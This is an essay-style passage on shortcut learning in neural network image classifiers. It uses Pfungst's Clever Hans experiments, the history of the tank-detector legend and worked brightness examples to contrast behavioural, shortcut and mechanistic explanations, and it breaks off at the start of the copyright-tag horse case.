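# Mechanistic and behavioural explanations of neural network classifiers: brightness, texture and other shortcuts

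## Clever Hans and two ways of explaining a classifier

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out his answers with a forefoot and was usually right, but he got them by watching the questioner and stopping when that person moved. Machine learning researchers use his name for a fault in image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier may label horse photographs correctly while responding to something other than the horse. People explain classifiers either by describing what they do ("it recognises horses") or by tracing how their internal parts produce the answer. The first way is quicker and often good enough, but it can mislead, as it did in 1904 when a number of respected naturalists concluded that Hans could do arithmetic.

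### The horse and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans free of charge every day around noon in a courtyard in northern Berlin. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes what a visitor would have seen. When someone asked for two fifths plus a half, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. For the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He seemed to read German, know the weekday of a given date, and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Strangers could get correct answers while von Osten was away, which made a simple circus trick seem unlikely.

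In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to investigate Clever Hans. They asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. They watched different parts of von Osten's body, one man the head, another the eyes and another the right hand, and saw no signals. In their statement of 12 September they ruled out deliberate signals and unintentional signs of the kinds known at the time, and recommended a serious investigation.

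The commission never claimed that Hans could think, though many newspaper readers thought it had. Stumpf explained afterwards, in his introduction to Pfungst's book, that the commission's wording allowed for an unfamiliar kind of signal. He had expected a faint nasal whisper, if anything. He could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed.

### What Pfungst tried

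Pfungst, one of Stumpf's co-workers at the Psychological Institute in Berlin, ran the experiments that October and November, mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. He first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. In the reading test, he showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the problem with numbers they both knew.

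| Task | Right answers when the questioner did not know | Right answers when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Trials in which the questioner knew the answer alternated with trials in which he did not, so nobody could blame a bad run on the horse's mood. When von Osten asked the questions, Hans tapped 14 for a card showing an 8 before his master had seen it, and 8 afterwards. For a 10, he tapped 17 and then 10. Keeping the answer from the questioner was sometimes not enough. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar dates right when the questioner did not know the weekday, but the horse's keeper, who was standing by, turned out to know those four.

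So Hans depended on some signal from the people around him. To find out which sense he used, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square and asked questions from where Hans could hear the questioner but not see him. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

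Von Osten had at first insisted on much smaller blinders. With those, it was doubtful in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans's view was blocked, and Hans got 72% of the doubtful trials right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse did not need his eyes.

Tests at different distances led to the same conclusion. Hans was accurate up to three and a half metres from the questioner. Between four and four and a half metres he got a third of his answers right, and beyond that none. Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, believing the test was about hearing.

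By then Pfungst had spotted the signal. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head rose with a very slight jerk, and Hans put his foot back. Observers with stopwatches tried to confirm that the head moved before the foot. It mostly did for Pfungst and for the explorer Schillings, who had become the horse's chief advocate. But for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the head moved first in more than half the trials in only three of six series, so observation alone left some doubt.

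Pfungst removed the doubt by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 and straightened up at 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave the same result. These were conflict tests, in which two cues point to different answers so that the experimenter can see which one the subject follows. The trials with blinders were removal tests, in which the experimenter takes one cue away and sees how far accuracy falls. Both tests have close counterparts in work on image classifiers.

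The same account also explained behaviour that had looked like intelligence. Von Osten bent lower when the answer was a large number, and Hans tapped faster the lower the questioner bent. Hans therefore tapped faster from the start when the answer was large, which made him seem to know how far he had to go. When Pfungst leaned further forward halfway through a count of 20, the tapping sped up in 31 of 34 trials.

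Finally, Pfungst played the horse's role himself. In the laboratory, 25 people each stood at his right and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand until he believed he saw a sign to stop. All but two of them made the same kind of head movement, seldom as large as a millimetre, and none of them knew what he was looking for. There was therefore no need to suppose that von Osten had invented a code.

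Pfungst did all of this work from outside the animal. He varied what the questioners knew, what Hans could see and how people stood, and he worked out the cue from the changes in the tapping. He had little to say about what happened inside the horse. He supposed that a horse's retina, and perhaps its brain, was better suited than a human's to detecting small movements. He also declined to draw conclusions about thought from the anatomy of the horse's brain, because views on how nerves underlie thinking were changing too fast.

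### Where "Hans can do arithmetic" was true

"Hans can do arithmetic" predicted the horse's taps well under most of the conditions in which people met him. Someone he was used to working with knew the answer and stood close by, in view, though Hans got worse towards evening. Von Osten rarely tested him under other conditions. He taught in strict order and asked only about what he had already taught. Stumpf regretted that he had never asked for the cube root of 729. Hans would presumably have tapped 9, and since he had not been taught cube roots, that correct answer would have damaged the theory as much as any wrong one.

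When Hans failed, his admirers said that he was stubborn that day, or that he had noticed the questioner did not know the answer and had lost respect for him. With enough of these excuses, the view that Hans could do arithmetic fits most of his failures too. But nobody could use it to predict that his answers would go wrong when the questioner stood four metres away, or that a man who asked for 13 and stayed bent over would get 20.

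Hans's training fairly clearly explains this behaviour. For years von Osten had given him bread and carrots for right answers. He meant to reward arithmetic, but the reward depended only on the number of taps, which Hans could get right by watching the questioner instead of calculating. Pfungst called the result "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education".

### Pictures, labels and test sets

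An image classifier learns under a similar arrangement. A computer represents a picture as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, so a photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide is 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that takes in those numbers, computes a score for each category on a fixed list, and outputs the category with the highest score. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted combination of numbers from the layer before and passes on the result.

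The weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. People collect pictures and label each with the answer they want, such as "horse" or "ship". A program then repeatedly runs the pictures through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. As with the carrots, only agreement with the right answer counts, and the procedure doesn't specify that the network should recognise a horse by its legs or mane.

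To measure how well training has worked, developers set aside some of the labelled pictures beforehand as a held-out test set. Testing on these pictures can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training data, but not that it exploits some peculiarity of the collection, because the held-out pictures come from the same source and share that peculiarity. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that misleading correlations in the training data often also appear in the data developers use to choose and test their models, so accuracy looks high throughout and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

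An external test set, from a different source such as another hospital or photo archive, is a harder test, but it can expose a shortcut only if the sources differ in that shortcut. Hans took a kind of external test whenever a stranger questioned him in von Osten's absence. About forty people got answers from him, and Schillings got reliable ones. These results impressed people but proved little, because the strangers unknowingly gave Hans the same cue.

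### Three explanations of one classifier

A behavioural explanation of a classifier describes the pattern of its outputs over its inputs. For a network that labels horse photographs correctly, the obvious one is "it recognises horses". A shortcut explanation names the cue in the input that drives the output, such as "it answers 'horse' when there is a copyright tag in the corner of the picture", which researchers found in one real classifier. A mechanistic explanation describes the network's internal parts, what each of them computes, and how they jointly cause the output. In an invented example for the same network, some early units respond to thin pale strokes, a later unit responds when such strokes line up as text near the bottom edge, and that unit's output raises the score for "horse".

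Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, require a mechanistic explanation to identify a system's component parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. They write about language models, but the definition comes from general philosophy of science and applies equally well to image networks. A complete printout of the weights would not meet it, because someone with enough patience could use the printout to reproduce every answer the network gives and still not know why it labelled a particular picture "horse".

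The shortcut explanation lies between the other two. Like the behavioural explanation, it needs no access to the network's internals. Anyone who can run the classifier can paste the tag onto a picture of a car, or cut it off a picture of a horse, and see whether the answer changes. Like the mechanistic explanation, it is a claim about causes. Millière and Buckner use an account of causation on which one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would alter the second while everything else stays fixed. Pasting in the tag is such a change, made to the picture rather than the network. If "It recognises horses" is just a summary of outputs, it implies nothing about which part of the picture matters.

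Millière and Buckner also argue that input-output behaviour is insufficient evidence about the underlying mechanism, and that serious research has to go beyond it. Pfungst's results suggest a qualification. If behaviour means a score on a fixed set of questions, Millière and Buckner are plainly right, since Hans's score was excellent. But an experimenter can learn far more from behaviour under deliberately altered inputs, and Pfungst used it to find the cue, predict new failures and control the horse at will. He could not learn from it how the horse's eye and brain turned a millimetre of movement into a halted foot, because many different mechanisms would have fitted his observations equally well. Whether the exact mechanism matters depends on what one wants to predict.

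A shortcut explanation can also be wrong in its details. The explanation that Hans watched for the questioner's head to jerk was slightly too narrow. Raising an arm, an elbow or a placard in front of the questioner's face at the right moment also made Hans stop tapping. Sideways movements had no effect, nor did reaching into the pocket that held the carrots. Raised eyebrows seemed to work, but Pfungst could not establish whether the head moved slightly too. Someone who tests a classifier by editing pictures has the same problems. The edits cover only the cues the tester thought of, and a single edit may change two things at once.

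### Why a description needs a domain

One can state the general difficulty exactly. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to a picture x, and d(x) for the label that some description of the network predicts. The domain of the description is the set of pictures on which d(x) = f(x). Now take two descriptions, d₁ ("it answers 'horse' when there is a horse") and d₂ ("it answers 'horse' when there is a tag"), and let S be all the pictures that anyone has available. It can happen that

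f(x) = d₁(x) = d₂(x) for every x in S, while d₁(y) ≠ d₂(y) for some y outside S.

Tests within S cannot separate the two explanations, because perfect accuracy on S supports both equally, but at most one of them is right about y. The claim that the network recognises horses is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which pictures it covers, and so is the claim about the tag. An account of the internals has the same limitation if the researcher traced them only on pictures from S.

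In practice, people describe a domain by a condition, such as "photographs from this archive" or "scans from these three hospitals", because nobody can list every picture in it. Such a description is itself a prediction, which one well-chosen picture can refute.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. At least three rules could have produced that result, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, performance fell to chance, so the network had been using location.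 They could have tested the pixel-counting rule with pictures in which object sizes were random.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. Knowing how a network is built can therefore rule out a candidate description before anyone runs a test.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as use in the real world. Shortcut learning means learning such rules. The paper sorts all the rules a network might learn by the data on which they fail. Some fail even on the training data, such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out pictures, which is overfitting. A shortcut rule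 passes the held-out test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. The cue that a shortcut rule relies on is called the shortcut feature, or simply the shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the classifier is meant to work. The intended feature is the property the designers wanted the network to use, which here was shape.

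On this definition a cue is a shortcut only relative to a purpose. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and say that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. One of their examples is a network that seems to classify cows well but fails when the cow is not standing on grass. For someone who will only sort pictures from one pasture, grass might be an adequate cue. The classifier is the same in both cases, but the description needs to hold on a different set of pictures.

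They also say that a good test on different data should involve a clear shift away from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be difficult for most current models. The last condition makes sense for a benchmark meant to drive progress, but it is less useful for finding out where a description holds, because a test that the network passes extends the known domain. If researchers look only at tests that models fail, they will find many limits without learning how wide the domain is.

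Geirhos and colleagues think many of these mistakes come from a tacit assumption that human-like performance must come from a human-like strategy. To illustrate this, they tell a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Their source is a personal communication, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. As a remedy, they adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals, and say that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its results.

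The canon is a sensible habit of caution, and it would have helped the people who examined Hans in Berlin. But it only assigns the burden of proof and cannot show which rule a given network has learned. If shape and location both account for every result on S, the canon favours location, and for some networks that will be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues add that networks may well acquire high-level abilities. Only a test in which shape and location predict different results can show which one a particular network uses.

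Delzer and Bender list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among the terms used by research communities that share one aim but seldom cite each other. A classifier that gets right answers by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, and new ones keep appearing, including outside image research. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, describes the effect as strong performance that relies on unintended or irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the labels, and finds that systematic checks of such datasets are still rare.

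The questions that helped explain Clever Hans's performance also apply to any of these classifiers. What exactly did people claim the classifier could do, and on which inputs did the claim hold? Did data from a new source, a deliberately altered cue, or an examination of the network's internals expose the failure? Was examining the internals necessary, or would testing the classifier on edited images have been enough?

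## Image brightness and the story of the tank detector

In the usual telling, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a forest with tanks in it and the same forest without them. They trained a network on half of the pictures, and it did very well on the other half, but on a fresh batch of photographs it did no better than guessing. Eventually somebody noticed that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the pictures of the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

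People have used the tank detector story as a warning about neural networks for more than thirty years. It probably never happened, but it describes a typical shortcut, and a real network could make the same mistake. Brightness is such a simple cue that one can work out on paper why a network would learn to use it and what different tests of that network would show.

### Where the story came from

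*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on Gwern.net, collects about twenty versions of the tank story. The earliest printed version it lists is in a 1992 article by Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus, who introduced it as a "legend" about one of the first uses of neural networks. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman noted that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out the word "legend". Neither the article nor the book cites a source.

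Versions of the story contradict each other on nearly everything. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in others under cloud. In one version the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in another, real tanks from plywood cutouts. In a third, it relied on the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range only in the morning. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984, told about pigeons instead of a network.

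Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told the tank story in 2011 with a different cause. In his version, the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, and the perceptron (an early kind of neural network) was measuring the total amount of light. He named no institution, person or date. He gave more detail in the same talk about a friend's perceptron that separated Bach chorales from students' chorales. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the notes in one bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets. His friend checked and agreed that this was the cue.

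The best candidate for the story's origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in a 2013 email, reproduced in the essay, that the story came from him. He recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a "random net" that had learned to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said from the audience that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the net might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone ever checked this.

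Researchers did work on detecting tanks at the time. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, described a two-level classifier for finding targets in aerial photographs, which they built at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania. The first level made decisions about local areas of the picture, and the second combined them. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough on tanks for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised money then went to a rival approach. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that Fredkin's question was about this project, that people later repeated it as a statement, and that nobody could correct them because the work was secret.

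That reconstruction is plausible, but its middle step is weak. There is no evidence that Kanal or Randall attended the Los Angeles meeting, and Fredkin's "random net" is an odd name for a system whose designers calculated its weights by statistical methods.

Kaufman also doubted the story because even early tellers called it a legend, it flatters listeners by making experts look foolish, and nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to correct it. He had also assumed that the work could only have happened a few years before 1992, but withdrew that point in 2017 when a reader showed him the 1964 paper. The lack of testimony from project members is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of these projects were secret. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report that became public only in 2005, describes a separate machine with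 adjustable weights that learned to tell tanks from background. It correctly classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, or 84.3% of all samples. Those figures imply that about five-sixths of the test samples were tanks, so a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. Neither the results nor the conclusions mention any confusion with brightness.

The tank detector story is much more likely to be a legend than an account of a real failure, because it has no source and its details vary between tellings. However, there were more tank detectors than the one famous candidate, and one of them may have failed in a way that no surviving document records.

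A very similar mistake did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whom the essay quotes. His group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers went through the insects one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, so the bubbles differed between classes. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap, which shows each pixel's estimated contribution to a prediction, revealed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

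### What the original preprocessing would have removed

The Philco system may have been unable to make the mistake in the story. The essay quotes a 1962 report by Kanal and several colleagues on how they prepared aerial photographs for classification. One step was a Laplacian, which according to that report "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest digital form, a Laplacian replaces each pixel value p with

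(sum of the four neighbouring values) − 4p.

If a sunnier day adds the same amount c to every pixel, the four neighbours contribute an extra 4c, the last term subtracts 4c, and the result is unchanged. Flat areas come out as zero whether they are light or dark, and only edges and spots remain. A network cannot learn the average brightness from such a picture, because the picture no longer contains it.

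This argument doesn't cover every version of the story. If stronger light multiplies the pixel values instead of adding to them, the Laplacian grows by the same factor, and some trace of the weather could survive. Sunshine also casts shadows, and a Laplacian keeps their edges. The preprocessing is therefore strong evidence against Minsky's version, in which the perceptron measured total light, but much weaker evidence against Dreyfus and Dreyfus's version, in which the network told woods with shadows from woods without. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* adds that the Philco photographs seem to have been taken in similar lighting, which would rule out shadows as a cue too, but it hedges because it finds the 1964 account of the processing hard to follow.

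Still, someone who knows only that the first stage discards average brightness can reject the explanation "it detects bright pictures" without running the classifier. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues could say that a convolutional network would not have learned the location of their stars and moons.

### A classifier made bad on purpose

Many people tell the tank story alongside one about a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the snow instead. This second story has a source, but the flaw was deliberate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a bad classifier to test whether people could spot it. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on the outputs of an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it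 predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Afterwards the students saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and displays the few patches with the largest weights.

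| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The students also answered the same questions twice, so some may have changed their minds just from looking again. The experiment is decent evidence that explanations help people notice a planted cue. It can't show how often such cues occur without being planted, although at least one writer in 2017 retold it as if the cue had arisen by accident.

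Calling the cue "snow" also slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers' description leaves open whether the classifier responded to snow or to anything pale in the lower part of the picture. A picture of a husky on white sand would have distinguished the two. If the classifier had labelled that husky a wolf, it would closely resemble the one in the tank story.

LIME would be poorly suited to finding a pure brightness detector. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If a network labelled bright pictures "tank", LIME would probably highlight the palest patches, and a reader could easily conclude that the network relied on the sky. Brightening and darkening whole pictures would be a better test.

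### Why brightness is easy to learn

In a greyscale picture, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose the tank pictures are on average only 5 levels brighter than the others, and single pixels vary with a standard deviation of 50. One pixel is then almost useless for telling the two groups apart. The best simple rule puts a threshold midway between the two averages, 2.5 levels (a twentieth of a standard deviation) from each, and is right about 52% of the time.

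Averaging over more pixels quickly makes the rule more accurate. The mean of n independent pixels has a standard deviation of 50/√n. With 400 pixels this is 2.5 levels, so the threshold lies one standard deviation from each class average and the rule is right about 84% of the time. With 1,600 pixels it would be right nearly 98% of the time. A person looking at the photographs would struggle to see a difference of 5 levels in 255.

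A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, but they are far from independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same tree or the same patch of sky. How well brightness separates the classes depends on how much the average brightness varies from picture to picture within a class. If it varies by 2.5 levels, the pictures behave as if they had 400 independent pixels. Photographs from all over the internet vary far more. If their averages vary by 25 levels, the 5-level difference gives an accuracy of about 54%, so a classifier gains little by learning brightness. The danger is greatest in a narrow collection, such as two sets of pictures of the same woods on two different days.

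A network can also compute average brightness easily, by giving every pixel the same small weight. During training, every bright picture in the tank class shifts all of those weights in the same direction, whereas a tank's outline shifts different weights depending on where the tank is in the picture.

### Two cues and two opposite verdicts

A network with two weights is enough to show how this preference affects tests. Let the label y be +1 for a tank and −1 for none. In the training data, the brightness input is b = 3y and the shape input is s = y. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but brightness arrives as a number three times as large. The network's output is

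f = w₁b + w₂s,

and the sign of f is its answer. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error ½(f − y)².

On the training data, f = (3w₁ + w₂)y. The slope of the error is 3(3w₁ + w₂ − 1) for w₁ and (3w₁ + w₂ − 1) for w₂, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. Starting from zero, training stops at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, where 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Other weights would fit the data just as well. For example, a network with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would use shape alone, but gradient descent from zero never reaches those weights.

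At the end of training, brightness supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of an output of 1, and shape supplies the other 0.1. Here is what happens to a picture of a tank (y = +1) under various changes:

| Change to the picture | b | s | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | tank |
| Brightness reversed | −3 | 1 | −0.8 | no tank |
| Brightness set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | tank |
| Shape reversed | 3 | −1 | 0.8 | tank |
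| Shape set to zero | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | tank |

Pictures without tanks give the same numbers with the signs swapped. Reversing brightness therefore flips every prediction, and setting it to zero flips none. Someone who ran only the conflict test would report that the network uses brightness and ignores shape, while someone who ran only the removal test would report that it doesn't need brightness. Both measurements would be correct, and the same two weights produce both results.

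The second result is also fragile. Without brightness, the output is only 0.1 from the point where the answer changes. If other details of the picture add random variation to the output with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network's accuracy stays nearly perfect on normal pictures but drops to about 84% without brightness.

Opening the network would settle all this by showing the values 0.3 and 0.1 directly. But a tester could learn nearly as much from outside by reversing brightness gradually. The answer flips when 0.3b falls below −0.1, which happens when brightness reaches one-ninth of its training strength in the wrong direction, and that reveals the 9-to-1 split between the cues. In a network this simple, the opposite verdicts are a reason to run more than one kind of test on the inputs, but they do not yet make it necessary to look inside.

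### Why training prefers some cues

The preference for brightness in this example comes entirely from the 3. If both inputs had been the same size, the weights would have been equal and each cue would have supplied half of the output. So a cue's reliability is separate from how easily training picks it up.

Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this preference is a simplicity bias, meaning that networks can rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complicated ones that predict the label just as well. Hermann and colleagues (2024) later separated a cue's predictability, which is how well it matches the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network learns it. They used artificial images and adjusted a cue's availability by changing how much of the image it took up. A change in light affects every pixel, so brightness should be about as available as a cue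 can be.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, try to derive availability from the mathematics of training. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of training pictures, which records how much a small training step on one of them changes the network's output on the other. One can break this table into separate patterns of output, its eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, for a continuous range of pictures). Each pattern has a number λ, its eigenvalue. For a very wide network that trains on squared error, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is its starting error times

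e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first.

Suppose that brightness and shape in the two-cue example still had sizes 3 and 1 but varied independently, and that the right answer was a number depending on both. The eigenvalues would be 9 and 1. When the error for brightness had fallen to 10% of its starting value, the error for shape would still be at about 77% of its own.

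Lim and colleagues are mainly interested in a different source of large eigenvalues, the number of pictures that carry a cue. They analyse a linear network, and assume that the data fall into clusters, most of them large groups in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Larger clusters give larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner. It also keeps an advantage at the end of training. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

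πₖm / (σ² + πₖm²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average scatter within clusters.

In an example with m = 1, two clusters that follow the shortcut each contain 47.5% of the data, and two that go against it each contain 2.5%. When σ² = 1, the weights are about 0.32 for the larger clusters and 0.024 for the smaller ones, a ratio of 13 to 1. When σ² = 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, so the advantage almost disappears. The lead lasts only when there is scatter, though it appears early on even without any.

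Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network, a very strong penalty on large outputs only brings the weights into the same proportions as training on squared error, which also favours the shortcut. This suggests that the shortcut is not explained entirely by the usual training objective pushing examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes, as an earlier explanation held. If it were, penalising large outputs should stop the network from favouring the shortcut.

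They also tested larger networks. One of their datasets, which closely resembles the tank story, contains photographs of pets in which 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs are dark. For their main test on ResNet-18, a standard image network, they used photographs of birds and of celebrities. They found that "shortcut labels" lined up better with the large-eigenvalue patterns than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions on the test set, so the predictions unsurprisingly matched those labels better than the true ones. The more informative result is that the shortcut labels also had high availability. A separate experiment with handwritten digits supports this result, since availability rose as the researchers enlarged a planted corner patch from 1 pixel across to 7.

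The theory covers linear networks and neatly clustered data, and part of it assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues warn that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the labels. The theory explains well why brightness has an early advantage, but nobody can yet use it to certify that a given photograph classifier is free of shortcuts.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked what a network learned over time from handwritten digits in two colours. It learned colour quickly, and relied mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the network rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. This agrees with the role of scatter in Lim and colleagues' formula. Using fewer pictures in each training step made the network rely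 less on colour. Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network already handle each cue. Under that assumption, training on all the pictures at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the right feature.

Li and colleagues measure shortcut bias on pairs of pictures that share one cue and differ in the other, so their score is a kind of conflict test. The two-weight network above scores 1, the worst possible, because its answer follows brightness in every such pair. A removal test would give the same network a perfect score. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about how much a network depends on a shortcut just because they define dependence differently.

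### Another definition of the category

Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the tank story to make a philosophical point. They wrote that when a network sorts new pictures in an unexpected way, one could equally say that it has failed to generalise or that it has been "acting on a different definition of 'type'" all along. On the second view, the network made no mistake, because it consistently sorted pictures by light and the researchers misread its outputs.

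This view has some merit, and it fits the point that a cue is a shortcut only relative to a purpose. It can also be tested. If the network's category is "bright picture", brightening a photograph of empty woods should change the answer to "tank", darkening a photograph of a tank should change it to "no tank", and the change should happen at about the same level of brightness each time. A network that relied on the edges of shadows would not show this pattern. Nobody in the story runs this test. The network's success on the half of the photographs kept out of training rules out mere memorising, but any cue that happened to differ between the original photographs with tanks and those without could explain both that success and the later failure.

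The two-weight network is harder to describe in this way. It follows brightness when the cues conflict and shape when brightness is at zero. Saying that it defines a tank as "0.3b + 0.1s is greater than zero" is accurate but only restates the mechanism. Saying that a network has a different definition of a tank helps when that definition is a shorter description that still predicts the answers, such as "bright picture".

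Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew a stronger conclusion, that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to match our sense of what counts as similar. Those conditions are stricter than necessary for brightness, because engineers can stop a network from sorting images by overall brightness with a line or two of code. But somebody still has to know that brightness is irrelevant to whether there is a tank, so Dreyfus and Dreyfus were right in the more modest sense that the network depends on human knowledge.

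### What standard practice now prevents

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argued in 2017 that a modern image network would be unlikely to make exactly this mistake. Its reasons still look sound, with some qualifications.

Normalisation rescales pixel values before the network receives them. Subtracting each picture's own average removes uniform differences in brightness, and dividing by each picture's own standard deviation also removes uniform differences in contrast. But many programs subtract one fixed average, calculated over the whole dataset, from every picture, which leaves a 5-level difference in brightness between two classes unchanged.

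Brightness augmentation is more direct. During training, the program randomly lightens or darkens each picture without changing its label. If these changes have a standard deviation of 25 levels, the accuracy of the brightness rule from the earlier calculation falls from 84% to about 54%, so the network can improve its accuracy much more by using other cues.

Developers also seldom train an image network from scratch on a few hundred photographs. They usually start with one that has already learned to classify a large and varied collection of images, often into a thousand categories. Average brightness could hardly distinguish that many categories. Such a network already responds to edges and patterns, although researchers disagree about whether it relies more on shape or texture. The essay adds that convolutional networks are biased by design towards detecting edges. This makes a rule based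 only on brightness less likely but still possible, because a filter with equal weights computes a local average.

These measures all work best against a uniform change in light, and someone has to decide that the change is irrelevant. That decision takes some thought with X-rays, where exposure and contrast settings can differ between machines. It would be easy for the tank photographs, but correcting for brightness would not be enough. A network trained on randomly brightened photographs, each with its average brightness subtracted, could still tell the sunny woods from the cloudy ones by their shadows.

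## Horse photographs recognised by a source tag

The copyright tag on horse photographs is a much better documented case than the tank detector, because the classifier was real and the pictures are public. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that found horses about equally well, and discovered that one relied heavily on the tag, a line of text near the edge of the picture. They noticed the tag by computing heatmaps and confirmed its effect by editing pictures. The edits are convincing, but researchers disagree about how far to trust a heatmap without them.

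### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

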